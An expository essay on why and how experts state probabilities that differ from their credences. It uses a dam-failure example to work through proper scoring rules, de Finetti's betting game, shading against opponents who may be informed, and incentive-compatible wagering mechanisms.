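# How experts shade probability estimates when opposed parties will use them

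## Credences, stated probabilities and the people who use them

Public agencies, courts and companies often ask an expert how probable an event is, especially when they have too few past cases to calculate the answer. This practice is called expert elicitation. The expert usually knows more about the subject than the people asking, so they cannot easily check her answer. She also usually knows who will use it and for what. If one of the users is an opponent, or if the number will help settle a decision she cares about, she may have a reason to give a figure other than the one she believes. Bookmakers and weather forecasters have long known about this problem. It now also applies to estimates of the risk from advanced AI, most of which nobody will be able to compare with outcomes for decades.

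An engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a dam will fail within ten years. A rival engineer thinks her judgement is poor and wants to bet against whatever number she gives. A safety official will order the reservoir drained if the probability reaches a preset threshold. Two campaigners are waiting to quote her. One wants the dam demolished, and the other wants to keep it for the electricity. All four have asked her how likely the dam is to fail, and she has only one belief on which to base her answers.

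That belief is her credence, the probability she actually assigns to the event. Jackson, in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, describes credences as something like levels of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and names the philosopher Rudolf Carnap as one of the first to use the term for a person's actual degree of belief. Jackson treats credences as mental states that can be fuzzy, messy and even incoherent, so they need not be as precise as a single number. The engineer may feel only that failure is unlikely but far from negligible, and the 10% simplifies that feeling to make the arithmetic possible.

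Her stated probability is the number she gives when someone asks, and it may differ from her credence. Titelbaum points out that even if people's probability statements never expressed their degrees of confidence, those degrees of confidence could still exist and matter to a theory of choice. According to Jolliffe (2008), in *The impenetrable hedge*, meteorologists speak of hedging whenever a forecaster's forecast differs from her judgement. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, called the match between judgement and forecast "consistency" and the match between forecasts and observations "quality", so a forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still be badly wrong.

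A person shades when she deliberately states a probability above or below her credence because of how others will use it. Shading is narrower than what meteorologists call hedging. If the engineer rounds 10.4% to 10% for tidiness, she states a probability slightly below her credence, but she has not shaded.

### Other sources of a distorted number

Suppose a report on the dam gives the probability of failure as 30%. If the engineer's credence was 10% and she wrote 30% because she wanted the official to drain the reservoir, she shaded her estimate. The same figure could have come about in several other ways, and a reader who sees only the figure cannot tell which.

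One possibility is motivated belief, a sincere credence distorted by interest or loyalty. An engineer whose firm sells reinforcement work may have spent years dwelling on cracks and failures, and may now think the chance is 30%. He reports what he believes. Decision analysts would call this motivational bias, which *Cognitive and motivational biases in decision and risk analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2016) distinguishes from biases caused by faulty cognitive processes. However, that category usually includes both conscious and unconscious distortions, so it does not separate shading from motivated belief.

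Selection can make the average estimates of two groups differ even if everyone is sincere and joining a group changed nobody's mind. For example, members of a society for removing dams might give an average of 30%, and the operator's staff an average of 3%. People who already feared dams may have joined the society, while people who did not were happy to work for the operator. The difference would then come from who joined or was willing to answer, and would not be evidence that anyone misreported.

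An expert can also get a probability wrong without trying to mislead anyone. An engineer with no stake in the outcome may read the wrong column in a table of failure rates and arrive at 30% instead of 10%. Such errors can also recur across a series of judgements. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 probability forecasts of rain with the weather that followed. The comparison suggested some relation between the forecasts and the observed frequency of rain, but Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

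The distinction matters in practice because a reward for honest reporting affects only the step from credence to statement. It can give the engineer who shades a reason to state his actual credence of 10%. The engineer who sells reinforcement work believes the probability is 30%, so he already expects to do best by stating that number. The reward may make him think harder, but it gives him no reason to state a number he does not believe.

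### The Brier score

Brier's paper includes rain forecasts, but it is better known for the way of grading forecasts it proposed. Brier worked at the United States Weather Bureau, where people had argued for decades about how to grade forecasts. He observed that a forecaster who knew the grading system might resort to "hedging" or "playing the system", since predicting how a forecast will affect one's grade is often easier than predicting the weather. He wanted a grade that would not tempt forecasters to do this, and he thought he had one for forecasts stated as probabilities.

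For a single event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the engineer states 0.10 and the dam fails, her loss is 0.90², or 0.81. If the dam holds, her loss is 0.10², or 0.01. She believes the probability of failure is 0.10, so her expected loss is 0.10 × 0.81 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.09. Stating 0.30 would lower her loss to 0.49 if the dam fails but raise it to 0.09 if the dam holds, which she considers far more likely, so her expected loss would rise to 0.13.

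| Stated probability | Loss if the dam fails | Loss if it holds | Expected loss at credence 0.10 | Cost of misstating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 0 | 0.1000 | 0.0100 |
| 0.01 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0981 | 0.0081 |
| 0.10 | 0.8100 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.4900 | 0.0900 | 0.1300 | 0.0400 |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.1600 |

The last column follows a simple rule. For a credence *p* and a stated probability *x*, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*². Multiplied out and rearranged, this becomes *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)². The first term depends only on what the expert believes, and she can do nothing about it by choosing her words. The second term is the square of the misstatement. It is zero when she states her credence and positive everywhere else, so honesty is her single best policy. (Brier's own formula adds up the squared distances for both outcomes,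 failure and no failure, which doubles every figure here and gives a scale that runs from 0 to 2.)

A payment formula with this property is a strictly proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define it as a rule under which a forecaster gets her best expected score only by stating her true belief. They treat scores as rewards to be maximized. Most of the more recent literature treats them as losses to be minimized, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes, but the argument holds under either convention.

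A payment rule can easily lack this property. Suppose the official paid the engineer in proportion to the probability she had given to whatever then happened. If she said 10%, she would receive 10 units if the dam failed and 90 if it held. If she believes the probability of failure is 10%, stating *x* gives her an expected payment of 0.1*x* + 0.9(1 − *x*), or 0.9 − 0.8*x*, as a fraction of the 100-unit maximum, so she does best by stating zero. Gneiting and Raftery classify this linear score as improper "despite its intuitive appeal". They add that skill scores, which rescale a forecaster's average score against that of a reference forecast, are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, although for the Brier version the gain from hedging becomes negligible as independent forecasts accumulate.

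Brier thought experience would teach forecasters not to misstate their probabilities. A forecaster who stated only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would soon find that he was "fooling nobody but himself". In Brier's worked example, ten forecasts of rain or no rain earned a score of 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had known that frequency and stated 30% every time would have earned a worse score, 0.42. The score therefore measures skill as well as discouraging misstatement. But the penalty for misstating exists only in expectation, or on average over many forecasts, and the engineer can learn less from it because she has only one dam. If it fails, the person who said 30% will have a better score than the person who said 10%, whatever either of them believed.

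The expected penalty for misstating a credence under the quadratic score is also small near the ends of the scale. An engineer with a credence of 10% who tells the public that failure is out of the question loses only 0.01 in expected score, a quarter of what she would lose by saying 30%. Other proper rules penalize the same misstatements differently. Under the logarithmic score, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, stating 1% raises her expected loss by about 0.14 and stating 30% raises it by about 0.12, while stating zero makes her loss infinite if the failure occurs.

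All of this assumes that the expert cares only about her score. The engineer who states 30% worsens her expected score by 0.04, but she still gains overall if the higher figure brings an outside benefit that she values more than that.

### Bets as prices

A bet attaches money to a probability in a different way. The simplest version is a contract that pays £1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. The buyer pays the seller a price *x*, and the seller owes the buyer £1 if the dam fails. At a price of 10p, a bookmaker would quote this bet as 9 to 1 against.

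The contract is worth 10p to someone with a credence of 0.10. If the engineer can buy it for 7p she expects to gain 3p, and if she can sell it for 15p she expects to gain 5p. At exactly 10p she expects to gain nothing from either side and is willing to take either, which is how Rabinowicz and Eriksson identify a bet that is fair for the person concerned. Separate contracts on failure and survival are unnecessary because selling the first amounts to buying the second, an equivalence that the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* includes as an exercise. If the engineer sells the contract on failure for 10p, she ends up 10p better off if the dam holds and 90p worse off if it fails. She would get the same results by buying a contract on survival for 90p.

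Philosophers once hoped to define credence by such prices, so that the engineer's credence would simply be the price at which she would buy or sell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* lists several difficulties with this view, including that a person "may have reason to misrepresent" her opinion through her bets. The rival's offer can give the engineer such a reason, because she must name the price and he then chooses whether to buy or sell, which makes her the price-namer and him the side-chooser. At 10p she is indifferent to what he chooses, but if she has some idea of what he will choose, another price may suit her better. Seidenfeld (2021), in *Some strategic aspects of forecasting with strictly proper scoring rules*, notes that this kind of pricing troubled the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti, who replaced bets with scores from about 1960.

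The price a person will pay for a bet can differ from her credence even when she isn't acting strategically. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a person who has £1, thinks rain tomorrow is 50% likely, and can pay 40p for a contract that returns £1 if it rains. Her expected profit is 10p. But if her utility is logarithmic in money, so that each further pound means less to her than the last, the possible fall to 60p slightly outweighs the possible rise to £1.60, and she should refuse. An observer who inferred her credence from the highest price she would pay would put it below 40%.

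A prize may also be worthless to the person who wins it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man in Britain who bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that the world would end, and who stood to win a million pounds. The *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* add that a price may measure the probability that the event both happens and leads to the winner being paid. If the engineer believes that the rival would not pay out after one failure in five, she should pay no more than 8p for his contract, even though her credence in the failure itself is still 10%.

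### Three routes to shading

The engineer's number can set the terms of a bet. The rival will trade at whatever price she names, so each penny she adds or subtracts changes what she stands to win or lose. This reason applies even if she doesn't care about the dam.

A stated probability can also change a decision. The official will drain the reservoir or leave it full depending on whether the stated probability is above or below the threshold. An engineer has a stake in that decision if she owns a house below the dam or shares in the company that runs it, or if she believes the official has set the threshold in the wrong place.

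A stated probability can also affect the expert's standing with employers, colleagues or the public, who do not usually grade forecasts by the Brier score. Yates studied how people appraise the probability forecasts they receive, and found that they cared whether a judgement was categorically "correct", paid special attention to how extreme it was, and wanted good explanations. An engineer whose credence is 10% but who says 1% has, by her own estimate, a 90% chance of looking more right to such an audience than a colleague who says 10%, and the misstatement worsens her expected Brier score by 0.0081. When the two campaigners quote her, they may sway the official as well as affect her reputation. If she depends on the goodwill of both camps, a figure that pleases one may lose her the support of the other.

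## Naming odds when the opponent picks the side

The rival wants a bet in which the engineer names a price and the rival then picks a side. This resembles a game that de Finetti proposed in the 1930s to measure credence. In the version that Seidenfeld describes, a bookie announces a price for each contract, and a gambler then decides whether to buy or sell each one, and how many. The bookie has to accept both decisions.

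The game is supposed to keep the price-namer honest because an error in either direction can cost her money. If the engineer names 15p, the rival can sell her a contract that she thinks is worth 10p. If she names 5p, he can buy one from her for half of what she thinks it is worth. Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, makes the point with a share dealer. A dealer who hears that a customer wants to sell BP shares has a reason to quote less than he thinks they are worth, and one who hears that the customer wants to buy has a reason to quote more. If the customer asks for a price without revealing which he wants, Gillies argues, the dealer has to give his true opinion. (Gillies adds that real dealers quote one price for buying and another for selling.)

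De Finetti also used the game to explain why credences should obey the rules of probability. In an example adapted from Seidenfeld, an engineer names 60p for the dam's failure and 70p for its survival. Her rival can then sell her both contracts for £1.30. Exactly one of them will pay her £1, so she loses 30p whatever happens to the dam. De Finetti called prices coherent if no combination of trades guarantees a loss, and he proved that prices are coherent only if they match some set of probabilities.

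However, the engineer's prices need not match her own probabilities. If she names 30p for failure and 70p for survival, they add up to £1 and the rival cannot guarantee himself a profit. The threat of a certain loss gives her a reason to make the prices add up to £1, but no reason to name 10p for failure rather than 30p.

### Pricing for a predicted opponent

Gillies's argument requires that the bookie not know whether the gambler wants to buy or sell. Seidenfeld considers a bookie who has a good idea of which it will be. The bookie's credence is *p*, and she expects the gambler to have a higher credence, *q*. She therefore names the midpoint, (*p* + *q*)/2. The gambler thinks the contract is worth more than that and buys it.

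If the engineer expects her rival to put the chance of failure at 30%, she names the midpoint, 20p. She sells him a contract that she values at 10p, so she expects to gain 10p. He would also have bought at 10p, but she would then have expected to gain nothing. Whether the dam fails or holds, she ends up with 10p more than if she had named 10p.

The midpoint is better for her than her honest price, but she could ask for more. If she were certain that his credence was 30%, she could name 29p and expect to gain 19p. At 31p he would sell to her instead, and she would expect to lose 21p. Naming the midpoint lowers her expected profit but leaves room for error in her estimate of his credence.

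The expert shades her number toward the opinion she expects her rival to hold, so she can shade it down as well as up. If she thought he put the chance of failure at only 2%, she could name 6p. He would sell, and she would pay 6p for a contract she values at 10p. So with the same credence, she might tell one opponent 20% and another 6%.

### How far to shade

The engineer will rarely know the rival's credence exactly. A worked model shows what she should do when she is uncertain about it. It assumes that she cares only about her expected winnings, that they trade one contract, and that the rival takes whichever side his own credence favours. It also assumes that she regards his opinion as no evidence about the dam. (An informed opponent would change the calculation.)

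Suppose she names a price *x*. If his credence is above *x*, he buys, and she expects to gain *x* − *p*. If it is below *x*, he sells, and she expects to gain *p* − *x*. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability she gives to his credence being below *x*. Her expected gain is then

(1 − *F*(*x*))(*x* − *p*) + *F*(*x*)(*p* − *x*) = (*x* − *p*)(1 − 2*F*(*x*)).

The first factor on the right is the amount by which she shades. The second is the probability that he buys minus the probability that he sells, which is zero at the median of *F*, the price at which she thinks he is as likely to buy as to sell. She expects to gain at any price between her credence and that median, where the two factors have the same sign, and to lose at any price outside that range, where their signs differ. Her best price therefore lies between her own credence and her median estimate of his. Naming her true credence is best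 only if it equals that median, in which case she can't expect to gain at any price.

If she thinks his credence is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then *F*(*x*) = *x* and her expected gain is (*x* − *p*)(1 − 2*x*). This is greatest where its slope, 1 + 2*p* − 4*x*, is zero, which is at *x* = 1/4 + *p*/2. If her own credence is 10%, she should name 30p. She thinks there is a 70% chance that he will buy and she will gain 20p, and a 30% chance that he will sell and she will lose 20p, so her expected gain is 8p.

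| Credence | Best price | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.5p | 12.0p |
| 10% | 30p | 8.0p |
| 25% | 37.5p | 3.1p |
| 50% | 50p | 0 |
| 90% | 70p | 8.0p |

In this model every best price falls between 25p and 75p, and people with the most extreme credences shade the most. Someone who knew the engineer was following the rule could recover her credence by doubling the price and subtracting 50p. But he would also have to know what she expected of the rival, which he could not learn from the price alone.

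The model also shows that Gillies's condition is too weak. An engineer with a credence of 10% who thinks her rival's credence is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100% knows very little about him, yet she states 30%. She does so because she thinks there is a 90% chance that he would buy at 10p. Honesty is her best policy only if she thinks he is equally likely to buy or sell at a price equal to her own credence.

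Better information about the rival makes shading more profitable. If she thinks his credence is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 60%, her best price is 20p and she expects to gain 3.3p. If she can narrow the range to 25% to 35%, she can name 25p, be sure that he will buy, and expect to gain 15p.

The number of contracts also matters, because de Finetti's gambler chooses it. Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, assume that a gambler trades in proportion to the advantage he thinks he has. If the rival does this, the engineer's gain is proportional to (*x* − *p*)(*q* − *x*), whichever side he takes. Her best price is then halfway between her credence and the average credence she expects him to have. Under this assumption, Seidenfeld's midpoint is the best choice even if she knows *q* precisely, since he would buy almost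 nothing at a price just below *q*.

Aldous and Bruss use the same assumption to study a bookmaker who can set separate prices for buying and selling. In one version the bookmaker knows the true probability, which they admit is unrealistic, and the gamblers' opinions are spread evenly around a consensus. The midpoint of the most profitable pair of prices is two-thirds of the true probability plus one-third of the consensus. If the true probability were 10% and the gamblers' opinions were spread evenly from 0 to 60%, the bookmaker would buy at about 7p and sell at about 27p. Aldous and Bruss quote Levitt's conclusion that real bookmakers exploit bettors' biases by departing from the price that would balance the two sides of the market.

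### Protecting oneself or exploiting the opponent

At 10p the engineer expects to break even whichever side the rival takes. At any other price, she expects to lose money if he takes one of the sides. At 30p, for example, she expects to lose 20p if he sells, so naming 30p benefits her only if she is right that he will probably buy. Someone who cannot predict her opponent, or who worries most about the worst case, has a good reason to name her own credence.

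If she expects only to break even, she has no financial reason to play. To profit from the disagreement, she has to name a price that is shifted from her own credence toward her rival's. Naming her true credence only protects her from an expected loss, and a confident player may not value that protection much.

Surprising odds are not necessarily shaded. A 2007 post on Econlib describes people who say they are sure a Democrat will win the 2008 election but refuse to bet at 100 to 1 and offer even odds instead. The post suggests that they may be bargaining for better terms, or may see even odds as fair or as the obvious place to settle. It favours a third explanation, that the prospect of losing money makes them admit how little they know. If so, they have become more honest with themselves and with the person offering the bet.

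### A score instead of an opponent

De Finetti came to think that the second player caused the problem. According to Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, de Finetti worried that either side might exploit a difference in information, competence or shrewdness. He therefore turned to a variant of the Brier score. Under such a score, the engineer gains nothing from her opinion of her rival, because nobody is waiting to trade at the price she names.

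Berkovitz argues that this changed how de Finetti measured probability but not what he meant by it. If the engineer's credence were by definition the price she names in the betting game, the price could not misrepresent it. De Finetti's worry makes sense only if she has a credence before anyone offers her a bet. Berkovitz concedes that some of de Finetti's phrases suggest the opposite view.

The score preserved coherence, the part of the betting game that de Finetti most wanted to keep. According to the abstract of *Proper scoring rules, dominated forecasts, and coherence*, his two methods lead to the same concept of coherence. The engineer who stated 60% for failure and 70% for survival would also do worse than necessary under the score. Seidenfeld shows that stating 45% and 55% would reduce her total loss whatever happened, from 0.65 to 0.605 if the dam failed and from 0.45 to 0.405 if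 it held.

Seidenfeld also found a strategic choice that scoring creates and betting does not. Someone who bets at honest prices expects to gain nothing, so she has no reason to care which currency she uses. A forecaster who pays a Brier penalty expects to lose something unless she is certain, so she prefers a currency in which she expects to lose less. In Seidenfeld's example there are three possible states, and a dollar is worth two-thirds of a euro in the first, one euro in the second and two euros in the third. A forecaster who values a dollar equally in all three states does best to report a probability of one-third for each if she pays her penalty in dollars. If she pays in euros, she does best to report one-half, one-third and one-sixth. She expects to lose $0.67 if she pays in dollars and €0.61 if she pays in euros. Since she values a guaranteed dollar and a guaranteed euro equally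 before she knows the state, she would choose euros.

Her preferences alone cannot show which set of numbers represents her credences. The organizer can stop her from choosing the currency strategically by fixing it in advance, but this ambiguity remains. It matters less for the engineer if a pound is worth the same to her whether or not the dam fails.

Berkovitz reads de Finetti's variant as further restricted to events that someone can verify, since a forecast about any other event never incurs a penalty. Bets have the same limitation, because nobody settles a bet on an unverifiable event.

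### A random price

Another solution keeps the contract but sets its price at random. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak described such a procedure in 1964 for finding the lowest price at which a person would sell a gamble. It adapts easily to probabilities. The engineer states a number *x*, and a computer then draws a price *r* between £0 and £1, with every value equally likely. She buys the contract on failure at *r* if *r* is below *x*, and sells it at *r* if *r* is above *x*.

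In de Finetti's game her number sets the price and the rival chooses the side. Here the computer sets the price and her number only determines whether she buys or sells, so she cannot get better terms by changing it. If she states her true estimate of 10%, she buys at every price below 10p and sells at every price above it, as she would want to. If she states 30% instead, the outcome changes only if the computer draws a price between 10p and 30p. She then buys a contract for more than she thinks it is worth and misses the chance to sell one at a profit.

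Averaged over all possible draws, her expected gain is 1/2 − *p* + *p*² − (*x* − *p*)². She controls only the last term, which is the same penalty she would face for misstatement under the Brier score. If her credence is 10%, she expects to gain 41 pence by stating 10% and 37 pence by stating 30%.

Whoever runs the draw has to pay for those gains. The engineer must also trust that the draw is independent of the dam and the number she gave. If the organizer can pick the price after hearing her answer, she faces an opponent again. If she dislikes risk, the procedure can also give her a reason to misstate her credence, as can a bet or a score paid in money.

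### Bets calculated from both reports

Two people who disagree may prefer to bet with each other, without a sponsor. Commonly, each states a probability and they bet at the midpoint. Aldous and Bruss call this a gentleman's bet, and note in a footnote that someone who was not a gentleman might consider misstating his probability.

*Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm* gives an example in which Artem thinks there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow and Baani thinks there is a 60% chance. They agree to bet at the midpoint of 70%, and neither will stake more than $10. Artem stakes $10 on rain against Baani's $4.29, and each expects to gain $1.43 by their own estimate. But if Artem waits to hear Baani's number and then claims to believe 65%, the midpoint drops to 62.5%. Baani must now stake $6 against his $10, which raises his expected gain to $2.80 and lowers hers to $0.40.

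The Even Odds algorithm prevents this by making the stakes depend on how far apart the two reports are. Let *a* be the higher stated probability, *b* the lower one, and *d* the maximum stake. The person who stated *a* puts up *d*(*a*² − *b*²), and the other puts up *d*((1 − *b*)² − (1 − *a*)²). These amounts still give midpoint odds, but the pot totals 2*d*(*a* − *b*), so it shrinks as the reports move closer together. Each person in effect receives the other's Brier loss and pays his own, both multiplied by *d*. He cannot change the other person's loss, so he does best by stating his credence, which minimizes his own expected loss.

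If both report honestly and the maximum is $10, Artem stakes $2.80 and Baani $1.20, and each expects to gain $0.40. If Artem claims to believe 65%, he gets better odds but stakes only about $0.63 against Baani's $0.38, so his expected gain falls to about $0.18.

He can get around the formula if Baani lets him change the stakes afterwards. Having claimed 65%, he might remark that the sums are absurdly small and suggest multiplying them by ten. Baani still expects to profit, so she may see no harm in agreeing. Artem's expected gain is now $1.75, more than four times what honesty would have brought him. He doesn't even need to risk more money than in the honest bet. Multiplying the stakes by 4.48 would bring his back to $2.80 and give him an expected gain of $0.78. (The post gives the multiplier as 7.37, apparently because it divides by Baani's stake instead of Artem's.)

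People may not notice the trick because they judge a bet by its odds. The post's author asked 34 people to choose between two bets on an event with a probability of 80%, without telling them the amounts. The first bet risked 3 parts to win 2, and the second risked 3 parts to win 1. Eighteen people chose the first bet, none chose the second, and eleven suspected a trick. Only five correctly said that they didn't have enough information to choose, since the second bet is worth more if its stakes are large enough. The sample is too small and informal to support a general conclusion. The author recommends agreeing on the maximum before anyone reveals a probability, and preferably using the same maximum for every bet.

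In *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014) describe a Brier betting mechanism for any number of people, in which all participants submit a probability and a wager at the same time. After the event, each participant gets the wager back, plus or minus an amount that depends on how their Brier score compares with the wager-weighted average of all the scores. Nobody can lose more than they wagered, and gains and losses sum to zero, so no sponsor is needed.

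Suppose the engineer and the rival each wager £10, and she states 10% while he states 40%. She wins £0.75 if the dam holds and loses £2.25 if it fails, so by her own credence of 10% she expects to gain £0.45. If she stated 30%, she would win £0.35 or lose £0.65, and her expected gain would fall to £0.25. Artem's later adjustment is impossible here because the wagers are final before anyone sees another person's probability. She might guess the rival's number, shade toward it and wager more to make up for the smaller stakes, but she would expect to earn more by stating her true credence with that same larger wager.

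Lambert and colleagues prove that, for participants whose beliefs are fixed, this is essentially the only smooth mechanism with a certain set of properties. Two of them are that nobody can profit by splitting a wager among false identities, and that a participant's expected share rises as his report gets closer to the true probability.

The guarantee of honesty weakens if participants can learn from one another. The total amount wagered may then be a clue to the outcome, for instance because well-informed people wager only when they have good news. A participant must report before seeing the total, but he can allow for what it might reveal. In Lambert and colleagues' example, a participant with a credence of 50% does best to state about 49%. This distortion is much smaller than the one in de Finetti's game, where an engineer with a credence of 10% may do best to name 30p. Lambert and colleagues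 also show that the bias shrinks toward zero as the number of participants grows.

### When the offer changes the credence

Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, raise a separate objection that applies even to people who don't want to mislead anyone. They argue that a person's willingness to bet depends on the credence she would have if she were in a position to bet, which may differ from the credence she has now. Frank Ramsey, who developed a betting account of probability independently of de Finetti, noticed this difficulty in 1926 and compared it to measuring an electric field by introducing a charge that disturbs the field.

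Sometimes the bet affects the event. A person may be fairly confident that she will fall asleep tonight, but if she bets on it, trying to win may keep her awake. The engineer might inspect the dam more often after betting that it will hold, making failure less likely than she thought when the rival approached her.

An offer can also be evidence. If the engineer suspects that the rival has seen something she has not, his wish to bet on failure may raise her credence from 10% to 15%. She could then honestly name a price of 15p, but it would reflect her belief after his offer, not before it. If an offer to buy raises her credence and an offer to sell lowers it, there may be no price at which she would accept both.

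Rabinowicz and Eriksson discuss a reply by Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb, who say that the bettor's credence after the bet is offered is the one that matters for her behaviour, and that her betting price does match it. Rabinowicz and Eriksson answer that the bet was meant to find out her earlier credence. This seems right for expert elicitation, because the safety official wants to know what the engineer concluded from her study of the dam before any betting interest affected her judgement.

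Another reply is that she really is disposed to bet at 10p, but loses the disposition as soon as someone offers her the bet. Philosophers call such dispositions finkish. The standard example is a wire that would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, except that the contact would trip a circuit-breaker. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find the reply attractive but doubt that it can be applied so widely, because a wire with a circuit-breaker is an exception, whereas an offer to bet could in principle affect a person's credence in anything.

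A random price and a score both avoid one part of the problem, because the engineer learns nothing about the dam from a computer's draw, and a score needs nobody to take the other side. But both can still give her a reason to influence the event. If she has stated a 10% chance that the dam will fail, she will get a much better Brier score if it holds, so she has a reason to inspect it.

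## Ranges, bounds and refusals when the opponent may know more

So far the rival has had opinions about the dam but no private knowledge of it. He could instead be an informed opponent, who may know something about the event that the engineer does not. Seidenfeld considers the extreme case, in which the bookie believes the gambler already knows the outcome.

Suppose the engineer believes that her rival knows for certain whether the dam will fail. If she names a price of 10p, he will sell to her if the dam will hold, and she will lose 10p. If it will fail, he will buy from her, and she will lose 90p. If she gives failure a probability of 10%, her expected loss is 0.9 × 10p + 0.1 × 90p, or 18p. Each penny she takes off the price saves her a penny in the likely case and costs her a penny in the unlikely one, so her best price is zero. She then loses nothing if the dam holds and £1 if it fails,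 which reduces her expected loss to 10p.

Seidenfeld reaches the same answer with a different argument. At any price between zero and £1, the engineer, as bookie, is sure to lose something, while at zero she has a 90% chance of breaking even. He calls this bold play in an unfavourable game. If her credence were above 50%, she would name £1 instead. Her price therefore shows only whether her credence is above or below 50%. An engineer who thinks failure almost impossible and one who puts it at 49% would both name zero.

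She is sure to lose at 10p because her rival knows which trade to choose. Her prices are still coherent in de Finetti's sense, because no trade he could fix in advance would make her lose both if the dam failed and if it held.

### A rival who may or may not know

Usually the engineer will be unsure what her rival knows. Let *L* be the probability she gives to his knowing the outcome. If he doesn't know it, assume as before that his credence is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that they trade one contract. Against an uninformed rival, a price of *x* gives her an expected gain of (*x* − *p*)(1 − 2*x*), from the earlier model. Against an informed one she loses 1 − *x* if the dam fails and *x* if it holds. Her overall expected gain is

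(1 − *L*)(*x* − *p*)(1 − 2*x*) − *L*[*p*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *p*)*x*].

The slope of this expression is (1 − *L*)(1 + 2*p* − 4*x*) − *L*(1 − 2*p*). Setting it to zero gives her best price:

*x* = (1 + 2*p*)/4 − [(1 − 2*p*)/4] × *L*/(1 − *L*).

The first term is the price she would name if she were sure that he knew nothing. The second is a correction that grows with *L*/(1 − *L*), the odds that he is informed. For a credence of 10%, the formula reduces to 30p minus 20p times those odds. If the result is below zero, she names zero.

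| Chance that the rival knows the outcome | Best single price | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30p | gain of 8p |
| 0.2 | 25p | break even |
| 0.5 | 10p | loss of 9p |
| 0.6 or more | 0 | loss of 10p |

An uninformed rival will probably overvalue the contract, so the engineer has a reason to raise her price toward 50p and profit from him. But an informed rival will probably sell to her, because the dam will probably hold, so she also has a reason to lower the price and limit what she pays him. Someone who sees only the price cannot infer her credence. A price of 10p could come from an engineer with a credence of 10% who thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival is informed, or from one with a credence of 20% who puts that chance at 62.5%.

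At *L* = 0.5 the two pressures cancel for every credence, since the formula then gives *x* = *p*. Her expected loss from naming any price then equals her expected Brier score for stating that number as a probability. In this model, a rival who is equally likely to know everything or nothing therefore gives her the same reason for honesty as a proper scoring rule does. This result depends on uninformed opinions being spread evenly. She would also have to pay 9 pence on average to take part.

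If she thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that he knows, she expects to lose at every price, so she would rather not name one.

### Two prices instead of one

Dealers in financial markets quote separate prices for buying and selling, partly because the person trading with them may know more than they do. Kythe, a programmer who works in finance, describes the practice in the blog post *Making Markets*. If a contract is worth $100 when a coin lands heads, someone who would buy it for $40 and sell it for $60 is "40 at 60" on heads. Kythe suggests choosing each figure by asking what probability you would give if you learned that someone wanted to bet against you at that price.

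Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of such quotes in 1985. In a simple version for the dam, one trader in five knows whether it will fail, and the others buy or sell at random. The engineer sets each price at what her credence would be after a trader asked for that side of the bet.

With a credence of 10%, she expects the dam to fail in 100 of 1,000 such encounters and hold in the other 900. In the 100 cases where it fails, all 20 informed traders buy, and so do half of the other 80, which makes 60 buyers and 40 sellers. In the 900 cases where it holds, all 180 informed traders sell and the other 720 split evenly, which makes 360 buyers and 540 sellers.

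Altogether she meets 420 buyers, and the dam fails in 60 of those cases, or about 14%. She meets 580 sellers, and the dam fails in 40 of those, or about 7%. She should therefore sell at about 14p and buy at about 7p. At those prices she loses money to the informed traders and makes it back from the others.

| Share of traders who know the outcome | She buys at | She sells at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10p | 10p |
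| 0.2 | 6.9p | 14.3p |
| 0.5 | 3.6p | 25p |
| 0.8 | 1.2p | 50p |
| 1 | 0 | £1 |

The engineer's credence is exactly 10% in every row. She is as sure of her analysis when she quotes 1p and 50p as when she quotes 10p for both, but she is more worried about who might accept. Neither price is shaded, because each is the probability she would sincerely hold after someone asked to trade at it. The average of the two prices in the second row, weighted by how often she expects to buy and sell, is 10%.

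However, a reader who takes the midpoint of her range as her credence may be badly wrong. In the row where four-fifths of the traders are informed, the midpoint is nearly 26p, because the upper price has moved much further than the lower one, which had only 10p to fall. A safety official who acted on the midpoint could drain the reservoir because the engineer feared being outwitted in a bet.

A range can also be wide because the person quoting it wants a profit. The break-even prices make sense for a dealer who has competitors. If the engineer is the only person offering bets, and the uninformed traders' credences are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, her best strategy is to sell at about 56p and never buy. She would then expect to gain 15p from each encounter, even if one trader in five knows the outcome. She could describe her view as "0 at 56", and an observer might mistake this for extreme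 uncertainty.

### Reasons to refuse a bet

If the engineer thinks that one trader in five is informed, she should refuse to buy or sell at 10p, even though she is sure that her credence is 10%.

This weakens a common challenge to forecasters, that anyone who believes a number should be willing to bet on it. In a footnote to Kythe's post, the blog's host attributes a version of this view to novices in Bayesian reasoning, who claim that a person should put a probability on any outcome and accept a bet either way. He thinks most people are wise to reject it, but also that a Bayesian should be able to quote a pair of prices for almost anything, since she can always widen the gap between them.

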